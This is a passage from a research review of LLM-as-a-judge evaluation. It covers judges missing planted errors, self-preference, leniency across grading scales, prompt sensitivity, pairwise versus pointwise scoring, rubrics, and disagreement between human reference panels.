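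That robustness may not hold when someone tries to deceive the judge. Li and colleagues also compared results on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, a version with deliberately misleading features added. Average scores across three measures were lower on JudgeBench-Pro by 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 for Claude Haiku 4.5. JudgeBench-Pro has more than three times as many pairs as JudgeBench, so the two sets may also differ in other ways.

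### Errors planted in good answers

CALM also lists overlooked fallacies as a bias, meaning that a judge ignores faulty reasoning when the final result is right. Zhou and colleagues object that this is a judgment error, not a bias, because the judge has misjudged the response's quality rather than reacted to something irrelevant. The distinction is useful in practice because a prompt can tell a judge to ignore length but can't make it penalize an error it hasn't noticed.

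In CALM, adding a fallacy changed only an extra 1% of verdicts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 8% for ChatGPT. But an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the judge noticed the fallacy, and another result suggests that it often didn't. When Ye and colleagues prompted models to look for the biasing feature, GPT-4 Turbo identified fallacies in only 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 46%. Both identified false authority in 84% of cases, and they identified padding in 90% and 100%, respectively.

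A more direct test is to put a known error into a good answer and see whether the score falls. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, using answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written to 500 prompts. They introduced 22 kinds of error, such as changing 1987 to 1887, replacing a formula with a wrong one, removing an essential fact, ignoring a formatting instruction, or changing only the final answer of a solution. People checked every altered answer and kept the 1,884 whose errors should have lowered the score.

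The five judges, all widely used at the time, missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average, even with the best prompts. They missed errors both when scoring single answers and when comparing pairs, and had trouble even with spelling and grammar mistakes. They did somewhat better when given a reference answer. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but gave the same score as before, much as Gemini 3 Pro did with the trigonometry exam answer.

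The test probably overstates how often a judge's score is unreasonable. On a coarse scale, a human marker might not take a whole point off a long answer for one misspelled word either. Doddapaneni and colleagues' human checkers decided whether an error deserved a penalty, but they didn't score the answers with and without the error. A coarse scale doesn't justify leaving the score unchanged when the final answer to a maths problem is wrong. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would almost certainly catch more of the plain factual and arithmetical errors.

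Stronger judges may not catch more omissions. Li and colleagues built a set of 139 hard pairs, each with a correct answer and a flawed one, without using the judges' mistakes to select them. When the flawed answer contained an invented fact, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer 81% of the time and GPT-4o 42%. When the flawed answer left out an important qualification, each chose the correct answer 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B did best on omissions, at 57%, although it was one of the weaker judges overall.

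An answer without its caveats reads as simpler and more confident, which may be why several judges preferred it. There were only 30 such pairs, so the scores below 50% could be due to chance. But even a score of 50% would mean that the best judge in the test couldn't detect this kind of flaw at all.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

Self-preference, also called self-bias, means that a judge scores its own responses higher than equally good responses from other models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own responses may deserve high scores, and a lenient judge may give high scores to all responses.

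CALM measures "self-enhancement" by comparing the average score a judge gives its own answers with the score other models give them. It reports only the size of the difference, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean that a judge favors its own answers. ChatGPT has one of the largest errors, at 8.9%, but it scored its own answers *lower* than the other models did (5.21 against 5.72). Qwen2-72B scored its own answers 16% higher than the others did, which could be self-preference or general leniency.

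Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used regression to separate these explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers. Three trained people rated every answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. In simplified form, the model is

judge's score = a + b × (human score) + g × (1 if the judge wrote the response) + f × (1 if a related model wrote it)

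Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow the human ones, g is its self-preference and f is its preference for models from the same family. Each judge has its own a, b and g. Suppose a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25. If people rate two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the one from another company's model and 0.65 to its own. The 0.25 difference can't come from quality, because people rated the two responses the same.

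GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses. The older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages were between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could decide which of them ranks higher.

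Errors in the human ratings can make self-preference look larger than it is. Random error flattens the slope b, as in regression to the mean. If the judge's own responses really are better than average, the flatter line predicts too low a score for them, and the difference appears as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that human error could inflate their estimates, though they got similar results when they used LLM scores as the reference.

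Much of what earlier studies called self-preference has little to do with which model wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge had to choose between its own answer and a better one from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also weaker. If the judge favours the third model's weaker answer just as often, it can't be favouring itself.

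On average, this comparison accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. On pairs of news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average of 49% of the vote and other models' inferior summaries 67%. Some real self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 42%.

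This result is more reassuring about self-preference than about overrating, because a judge that gives 42% of its vote to a wrong answer it didn't write is still overrating wrong answers. Most of the judges were also from 2024 or earlier.

Newer judges still favour their own output on some tasks. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models predict whether computer code would pass particular tests, then checked the predictions by running the tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass if it had written the code as if an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely made this mistake with other models' code. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a medical benchmark, where the reference was a vote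 among five other models, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its usual leniency would predict.

One explanation is that judges tend to miss errors they also made when answering, as in Krumdick and colleagues' experiments. Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by their average difficulty for the 12 judges, and GPT-5's ratio stayed high in most groups. But this doesn't rule out the explanation, because some problems may be hard for GPT-5 in particular.

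Another explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)]

where N is the number of words or word fragments and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each one after reading those before it. Low perplexity means that the text holds few surprises. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing likely words. A preference for predictable text would therefore look like self-preference, but it would also raise the scores of bland or familiar text by anyone else. Earlier research that Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite did find higher scores for text with lower perplexity.

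More recent evidence is mixed. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more to a judge's ability to recognise its own output and to the output's length than to perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with texts of matched quality, the author's name shown to the judge affected its ratings but the true author did not. If predictable wording were enough to raise a rating, the true author should have mattered too, unless the texts were about equally predictable. The result also suggests that hiding the author's name is an easy precaution.

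### Do people fall for the same things?

People seem to share at least some of these preferences. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, the LLM judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this relationship almost disappeared once the regression controlled for the human ratings, so the judges favoured length about as much as the trained human raters did. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which both people and LLM judges often overlooked misinformation and were swayed by authority and style.

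The result for length may mean that longer responses were better and both people and judges were right to prefer them, or that both gave length too much credit. In the second case, comparing judges with human ratings would not reveal the bias. Experiments that pad a response without changing its content can distinguish these explanations, but neither CALM nor JudgeBiasBench had people rate the altered responses, so they can't show whether padding would have influenced people less than it influenced the judges.

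## Do the scale and the form of the question change the inflation?

A judge can score the same response differently when given a longer scale, a fuller description of the grades or a second response to compare. Many of these changes help the judge rank responses correctly, but few make its scores match human scores. Neither a longer scale nor a comparison shows the judge how good a response must be to deserve a given score.

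### Why a response rated alone gets a high mark

A score of 6 out of 10 means little unless someone has defined what a 6 looks like. Human essay raters often learn this from examples. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) quotes a procedure in which a committee selects several "anchor papers" for each score, and raters rely on them heavily. An LLM judge given only a response and a request for a number has no such examples. If the prompt doesn't describe the low grades either, the judge has no clear basis for giving them.

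The judge then has to rely on a general impression, which tends to be favourable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most responses look strong when there is no better one to compare them with. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) suggests that models learned to be lenient from their training text, because people tend to be kind when they evaluate others in writing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests its own directly.

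Girrbach and colleagues measured how high the scores are, using 5,000 prompts from a public training set, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve open models, with 7 to about 70 billion parameters, scored each response individually on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale. The rejected responses scored only slightly below the preferred ones. Qwen2.5 72B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

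These averages don't measure inflation, because no human scored the responses and a response can lose to a better one and still be good. But they do show that describing the low grades does not by itself make judges use them, because the prompts described every grade. A 3 out of 10, for example, was for a weak response with notable gaps or questionable truthfulness.

### Ties, and what a longer scale does to them

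When scores cluster near the top, many pairs tie. On the five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. Counting ties as agreement raises its agreement rate to 92.6%. The table gives this breakdown for four of the judges, as percentages of all pairs.

| Judge | 1–5: right order | 1–5: tied | 1–5: wrong order | 1–10: right order | 1–10: tied | 1–10: wrong order |
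|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Selene-1 70B | 50.0 | 43.8 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

The longer scale reduced ties for every judge, but some of the new rankings were wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of ties fell by about 15 percentage points, and 11 of those points became correct rankings. For InternLM2.5 20B, it fell by 35 points, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect rankings. A longer scale lets a judge record differences it can already detect, but otherwise it mostly adds noise.

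### Using the probabilities behind a score

An LLM produces its score by choosing from a probability distribution over the possible numbers. The usual output keeps only the chosen number. A probability-weighted score uses the whole distribution:

S = Σ n × p(n)

where p(n) is the probability that the judge gives to score n. Suppose a judge has the following probabilities for two responses.

| Score | Response A | Response B |
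|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Most likely score** | 4 | 4 |
| **Weighted score** | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Both responses would normally get a 4. The weighted scores separate them because the judge gave some probability to lower scores for B but not for A. If people gave A a 4 and B a 2, the weighted scores rank the responses correctly, but B's score is still 1.5 points too high, and the average inflation has only fallen from 1 point to 0.95.

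Shifting and stretching weighted scores doesn't change their order, so Girrbach and colleagues argue that these scores solve the calibration problem. But the size of the shift has to come from human ratings, because the probabilities don't show it.

Their results fit this. Over ten sets of paired responses, weighting raised the share of pairs in the right order from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. The correlation with reference ratings on single responses barely changed for either model. For Qwen3 32B, weighting lowered the share in the right order from 75% to 57% and the correlation from 0.55 to 0.16. Weighting alone may not explain these gains and losses, because the two methods also used different prompts. The judge wrote feedback before giving an ordinary score, but gave only a number for a weighted one.

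Written reasoning makes a judge more certain of one score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the weighted score consistently beats the most likely one, but that the two become similar once the judge has reasoned in writing. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that weighting usually helps.

Weighting can also make a judge more consistent with itself. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted how often a judge's scores for two responses conflicted with its pairwise verdict. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% with whole numbers on a five-point scale to 14.9% with weighted scores on a finer scale. Part of that drop is automatic, because they counted tied scores with a clear pairwise winner as a conflict, and weighting removes most ties.

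### Five, ten or a hundred points

The best direct comparison of scales, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that LLM judges agreed most closely with human raters on a scale from 0 to 5. The study used 150 items from six benchmarks, covering tasks such as summarising, moral choices and spotting toxic text. Twelve graduate students and six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

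They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one rater scores higher than the other. For two raters and a large sample it is approximately

ICC = 2 cov(h, j) / [var(h) + var(j) + (j̄ − h̄)²]

The last term is the squared difference between the two averages, so inflation lowers the result. The ten responses at the start of this report have a correlation of 0.91 but an ICC of only about 0.6.

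| Scale | ICC, average human against average judge | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The differences are small and don't hold on every benchmark. On MT-Bench questions, 0 to 10 was the best scale (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), and on sentence similarity it was 0 to 100. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The gaps are also unsigned, so they don't show whether the shorter scale made judges less generous. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available grades can't explain the result.

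Liu and colleagues found that the best scoring range depends on the judge and the dataset. In *PersistBench* (2026), three judges agreed with each other more on a five-point scale than on scales of six to ten points, but this result came from 30 samples and doesn't show whether the judges agreed more with people. A scale from 0 to 5 is a sensible default, though there is little evidence for it.

### Small changes to the prompt

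Changes that should make no difference can shift a large share of individual scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began looking for such effects in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added one example of a 4-point response to a prompt and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. They then tested five judges on a five-point scale, with randomness in the judges' output turned off.

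Listing the grade descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Replacing the digits with Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on one dataset. Most changes were probably one point, since changed scores moved by about 1.2 points on average for GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B on the largest dataset.

The overall distribution of scores moved much less. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top grade to more than half of the responses with the ordinary prompt, and changing the order or the labels did not fundamentally alter its preferences. These changes altered individual scores but left most of the judge's leniency in place. Some slightly improved the correlation with human scores. A reference answer with a grade attached had a stronger effect. When that grade was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended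 to give similar grades to the responses they judged.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) attributes the effect of order to position bias. A judge choosing from a list of described grades is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and models tend to favour options in particular positions. Averaging scores over a few random orders of the grades reduces this bias, but it improves agreement with people mainly for models whose bias is strong.

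### Rating chief executives, job applicants and typists

Rilke and Sliwka tested how the form of the question affects ratings of people's work, where human leniency is well documented. They used GPT-5-mini as the judge and ran three experiments, giving it better information in each successive one.

In the experiment with the least information, the prompt gave only the name of a chief executive and an S&P 500 company, and asked for a rating of that person's 2024 performance. On a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% of the executives received the middle grade, "meets expectations", and very few received either of the two lowest. A second prompt defined the grades as fifths of all S&P 500 chief executives, so each grade should have gone to 20% of them. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% in the bottom fifth, which is one person out of about 500, and 3.4% in the next fifth. The average grade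 was 3.6 instead of 3.

A judge with no information about somebody could reasonably choose the middle grade. That would explain why so many grades were in the middle, but not why high grades were so much more common than low ones.

Rating five chief executives in one prompt spread the grades out more, but only 0.8% fell in the bottom fifth. The average rose because the share of top grades grew more than the share of bottom grades.

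In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five intended levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without seeing the intended level. When the judge rated applications one at a time on the verbal scale, it gave most of the worst ones a 2 or a 3 instead of a 1. Here, rating five together lowered the average by about a quarter of a grade. When the judge rated five together and the grades were also defined as fifths, it put close to 20% of the applications in each grade. Some of the apparent leniency may come from the writing model, which may produce a mediocre application when asked for a terrible one.

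Rilke and Sliwka conclude that comparison counteracts whichever bias is stronger, which was crowding in the middle of the scale for the chief executives and generosity for the applicants. The two experiments fit that conclusion, but they also differ in many other ways.

The third experiment used records of 260 online workers who had typed text from hard-to-read images. For each worker, GPT-5-mini received the number of images typed correctly out of ten on one random page, along with the average (42.5%) and spread for all workers. With verbal grades, 56.5% of the ratings were still in the middle. With grades defined as fifths, both the leniency and the crowding disappeared, even though the judge rated each worker separately.

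When asked for a score from 0 to 100, GPT-5-mini gave scores very close to the best statistical estimate of a worker's performance over all ten pages. A worker who got 3 out of 10 on the visible page received about 36 rather than 30. The higher score was justified because a bad result on one page is partly bad luck (regression to the mean). Human supervisors with the same information rated workers about 10 points higher when the rating set the worker's bonus, but GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change.

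So a judge can rate weak performance without leniency if it has an objective measure and knows how others did. Few chatbot responses come with such a measure. Grades defined as fifths also measure rank rather than quality, because somebody has to be in the bottom fifth even if all the work is good.

### Pairwise comparison as a remedy

A judge can be much more accurate when it compares two responses side by side than when it scores each one alone. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an essay-scoring experiment by Shibata and Miyamura with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. On a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements most, the judge rose from 0.021 when it scored essays one at a time to 0.633 when it compared them. The experiment used one small model and one set of essays, and most judges do better than this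 one at scoring responses individually.

Pairwise comparison also makes a judge more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote whichever of two MT-Bench responses the judge had rated lower, making it more assertive, complicated or flattering without changing its content. Across four Llama and Qwen judges, this reversed the preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judge scored the responses separately.

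One reason is that the judges almost never declared a tie. When they compared two responses that followed every formatting instruction equally well, they called a tie in 2% to 7% of cases. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. A judge that doesn't call a tie has to choose based on some other difference, and style is often the only one left.

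When a response broke some of the instructions, separate scores usually identified it as the worse one, even after the rewriting made it more assertive. This accuracy matters because a judge that gave every response a 7 would also be unaffected by changes in style. Pairwise verdicts became much less accurate after the rewriting, especially when the response broke only one or two of the three instructions. Separate scores were therefore the better choice for checking plain rules like these.

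*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows that a pairwise win can mean little. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. Their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they kept picking winners. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts on unequal pairs should be steadier.

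A pairwise win shows which response is better, not whether either is acceptable. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, one still wins. Mao and colleagues point out that applications such as educational feedback need each response to be judged on its own.

Comparing every response with one that people consider barely acceptable would partly solve this, because a response that lost would fall below an acceptable standard. But the result would depend heavily on which response was chosen for the comparison. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that when a benchmark compares all models with one fixed opponent, the choice of opponent matters as much as the choice of judge.

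### Rubrics as a remedy

A rubric breaks quality into criteria that are more definite than general merit. In *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a model's score is the percentage of yes answers across all questions. Other benchmarks show the judge a similar list but ask for a single score from 1 to 10, which can still reflect a general impression.

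Separate verdicts make it easier to see what a judge missed, but easy criteria can still make the total too high, even if every verdict is right. If nine of ten criteria cover matters such as tone and structure, and the tenth covers whether the dose is safe, an answer with a dangerous dose can score 90%. The writer of the rubric can prevent this by making the tenth criterion a condition for passing.

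A rubric also doesn't guarantee that judges apply its levels as people do. The essay judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested had rubrics, but they still compressed the scale and scored up to one level too low.

Evidence is mixed on how detailed a rubric should be. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) finds that detailed guidelines help when the judge gives one overall score, while short keywords usually work better when it scores several traits. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), GPT-4o marked physics exams and agreed well with human raters on answers that were clearly right or wrong, but much less on partly correct ones. With a checklist, agreement on the partly correct answers improved when the prompt contained no worked example but became sharply worse when it contained one.

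Making a rubric clearer to LLM judges may not make them agree more with human raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed, without using human ratings. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human raters.

Two reasonable rubrics can measure different things. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) applied two rubrics to the same hints from a conversation assistant, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.26, depending on the model that wrote the hints. Under one rubric, both judges preferred the assistant without a memory of earlier conversation, by 3.70 to 3.16 in one case, although human evaluators and automatic measures both favoured the version with memory. This was one of several reasons the researchers stopped relying on that rubric.

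## Whose ratings should count when humans and judges disagree?

Every measure of overrating described so far treats the human score as the true one. If the human score is wrong, a judge that scores the response correctly will appear to overrate or underrate it. Random error in human ratings causes some of these apparent misratings through regression to the mean, but human scores can also be wrong in ways that averaging more raters won't fix.

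Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a false date in a long answer, and a second look can correct this. One may also know too little about the subject to assess the answer, and a better-qualified panel can make up for that. But two careful, well-informed raters may still want different things from a good answer. In that case there may be no single true score, and a judge can overrate a response only relative to somebody's standard.

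### Two panels, the same summaries

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with two human panels that had rated the same news summaries. The summaries came from SummEval, a public set of 1,600 that 16 systems wrote from 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

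The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on which quality was rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. Whether the judge looks fairly good or useless therefore depends on which group's ratings it is compared with.

The judge's ability doesn't explain the gap. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Narayanan also tested five smaller Qwen2.5 models. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never rose above about 0.05.

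Researchers often check a human reference by estimating its reliability, which is how closely a panel's average would match that of another panel of the same size and kind. If two single raters have a correlation of R₁, the reliability of an average of k raters is

R_k = k × R₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × R₁]

Two crowdworkers' coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.49, so the average of five crowdworkers' ratings has a reliability of 0.83. Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with the judge's. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √R_k, where R_k is the reliability of the average of k ratings. The table shows the effect of this correction on the coherence scores.

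| Coherence | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the judge | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Correlation after correcting for noise | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Share of variation explained by which system wrote the summary | 30% | 0.6% |

The correction barely changes the crowd figure because the crowd average contains little noise. But reliability measures only whether raters agree with one another, and they can agree while rating the wrong thing. For example, five people who scored every summary by how much they liked the article's topic could be perfectly reliable.

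The last row of the table shows that the crowd ratings hardly depended on which system had written the summary. The 0.6% is no more than chance would produce, although the ratings did vary somewhat from article to article. The 16 systems almost certainly differed in quality, so ratings that hardly differ between them are a poor reference for ranking systems.

Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right. The experts agreed with one another partly because they rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated only once.

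The cause of the split is unknown. Narayanan finds that neither the length of the summaries nor a tendency to give all four qualities the same score can explain it. A clerical error may have attached the crowd ratings in the released data to the wrong summaries of the right articles. In that case, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and their ratings would vary by article but not by system. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but such an error wouldn't change those figures. The error would make the result worthless as evidence about crowdworkers, but the noise correction would not have detected it either.

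The judges look worse when compared with both human panels combined than with the experts alone. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used scores from seven open judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the quality of the same summaries the humans rated. The same judge estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with estimates from the three experts and 0.41 with estimates from all eight human raters.

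### An exam answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

Experts can disagree just as sharply. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked answers to a mock Thai bar exam out of 10. Their marks for one answer were 1, 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6.

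| Human reference | Human score | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | +4.5 to +5 |
| Examiner B | 7 | −1.5 to −1 |
| Examiner C | 8 | −2.5 to −2 |
| Average of all three | 5.3 | +0.2 to +0.7 |

The judges gave a much higher score than examiner A and a lower one than B and C. They look most accurate when compared with the examiners' average, although no examiner gave a score close to 5.3.

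All three examiners agreed that the student had reached the right conclusions but hadn't named the section of the law on good faith that the official answer treats as decisive. Under the Bar Council's grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The rules don't specify where an answer with this omission belongs. Examiner A considered the omission fatal, while B and C gave credit for covering the section's substance. All three LLM judges also noticed the omission and named the missing section in their explanations.

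This was the most extreme disagreement in the study. The three examiners all marked the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions, and most of the disagreement came from three answers with the same omission. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but works for any number of raters. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three judges. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges, so the examiners were nearly as consistent as the judges on the other 12.

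The choice of examiner still affects how the judges compare with humans on average. Over the 15 answers, the judges' averages ranged from 5.9 to 6.2, at least 1.2 points above examiner A's average of 4.7 but slightly below the 6.3 that examiners B and C each averaged.

The study also tested 23 other judges, including GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and several small open models. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged at least 5 points, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A's marks, averaging 2.3, though it gave one of the three answers 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that judges converge on the majority's reading and miss the minority's. Anyone who picks a judge for its agreement with the whole panel will tend to get one that marks like examiners B and C.

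A two-to-one majority is weak evidence of how most Thai examiners would mark these answers. On the answer that the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, the three main judges also chose a middle grade that no examiner had used, so they didn't fully agree with the majority. It's safer to conclude that judges from many companies penalized the omission less than one qualified examiner did.

A judge can also give a defensible score for a bad reason. GPT-5.4-mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 to 8, close to the scores from Examiners B and C. But in its explanations, it typically described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete and still awarded the grade for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. Examiner B gave a similar score because the reasoning seemed good. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a judge read the rules differently or failed to apply them.

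### When people agree with each other

If human raters agree closely with each other but the judge doesn't match them, noise in the human scores isn't a plausible explanation. The nine annotators in Tiwari's test agreed almost perfectly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 and an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of all nine. Yet both judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched that average poorly and scored too high.

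A difference in taste also probably doesn't explain much of this, because LLaMA-3-8B did worst on maths, where answers are mostly right or wrong. Its scores for maths answers had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03) and were off by an average of 36 points out of 100. Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the same answers had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores.

Such close human agreement is unusual, and even the trained essay raters in Sunkavalli's study didn't come near it. The answers in Tiwari's test came from a tiny model, so many may have been obviously bad and easy to score. The paper doesn't describe the annotators' backgrounds, and close agreement doesn't prove they were right. But for simple questions like these, nine people who agree are a much better reference than two small judges that disagree even with each other.

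Judges also tend to match people's ratings better where people agree with one another. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) showed this in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* with UPHELD, a collection of everyday conversations by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternatives to the next turn of each conversation, and five annotators rated how closely each alternative matched the writer's version. The annotators' average kappa was only 0.33, and all five gave the same rating about a quarter of the time.

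The table shows the judge's agreement with the most common human rating. The main text of the paper doesn't name the judge model.

| Annotators who gave the most common rating | Judge's agreement, 1-to-5 scale | Judge's agreement, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Some of this pattern would be expected from any rater, because when only two of five people chose the winning rating, another person would often miss it too. The last row is more informative. On the five-point scale, the judge missed more than a third of the ratings on which all five people agreed, and these cases are a good place to look for judge errors.

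But even there, the judge may have been following different rules. The annotators' instructions capped the content rating at 3 for a reply that contained everything in the writer's version but was wordier. The judge's prompt had no such rule, so the judge could give that reply a 5 and look too generous while following its prompt. When Subasic and colleagues gave the judge the annotators' instructions, its correlation with the human content ratings fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36. The missing rules therefore don't explain the weak correlation, though they might still affect how high the scores are.

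Agreement among judges can't replace agreement among people. Cong and colleagues measured how far each summary's ratings differed from those predicted by its quality and the raters' usual severity. The summaries with the largest differences were mostly not the same for judges as for people, and the rank correlation between the experts and the larger judges was only 0.09. Judges had relatively more trouble rating consistency with the article, while people had relatively more trouble rating coherence.

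A judge can seem better than human raters on responses that divide them. If two people rate a response 2 and 4 and the judge gives it a 3, the judge is closer to each of them than they are to each other. This doesn't show that the judge is better, because a third person might also have given it a 3. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested this by putting a human rater in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, that person also appeared to beat the other raters, as GPT-4 Turbo had when judging whether a summary covered the code adequately. The apparent advantage came from selecting summaries on which the other raters disagreed.

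When the study compared judges and people on equal terms across all items, the best judges from three earlier studies (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) did worse than an individual human rater. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than those earlier judges.

### Careless, tired and inconsistent raters

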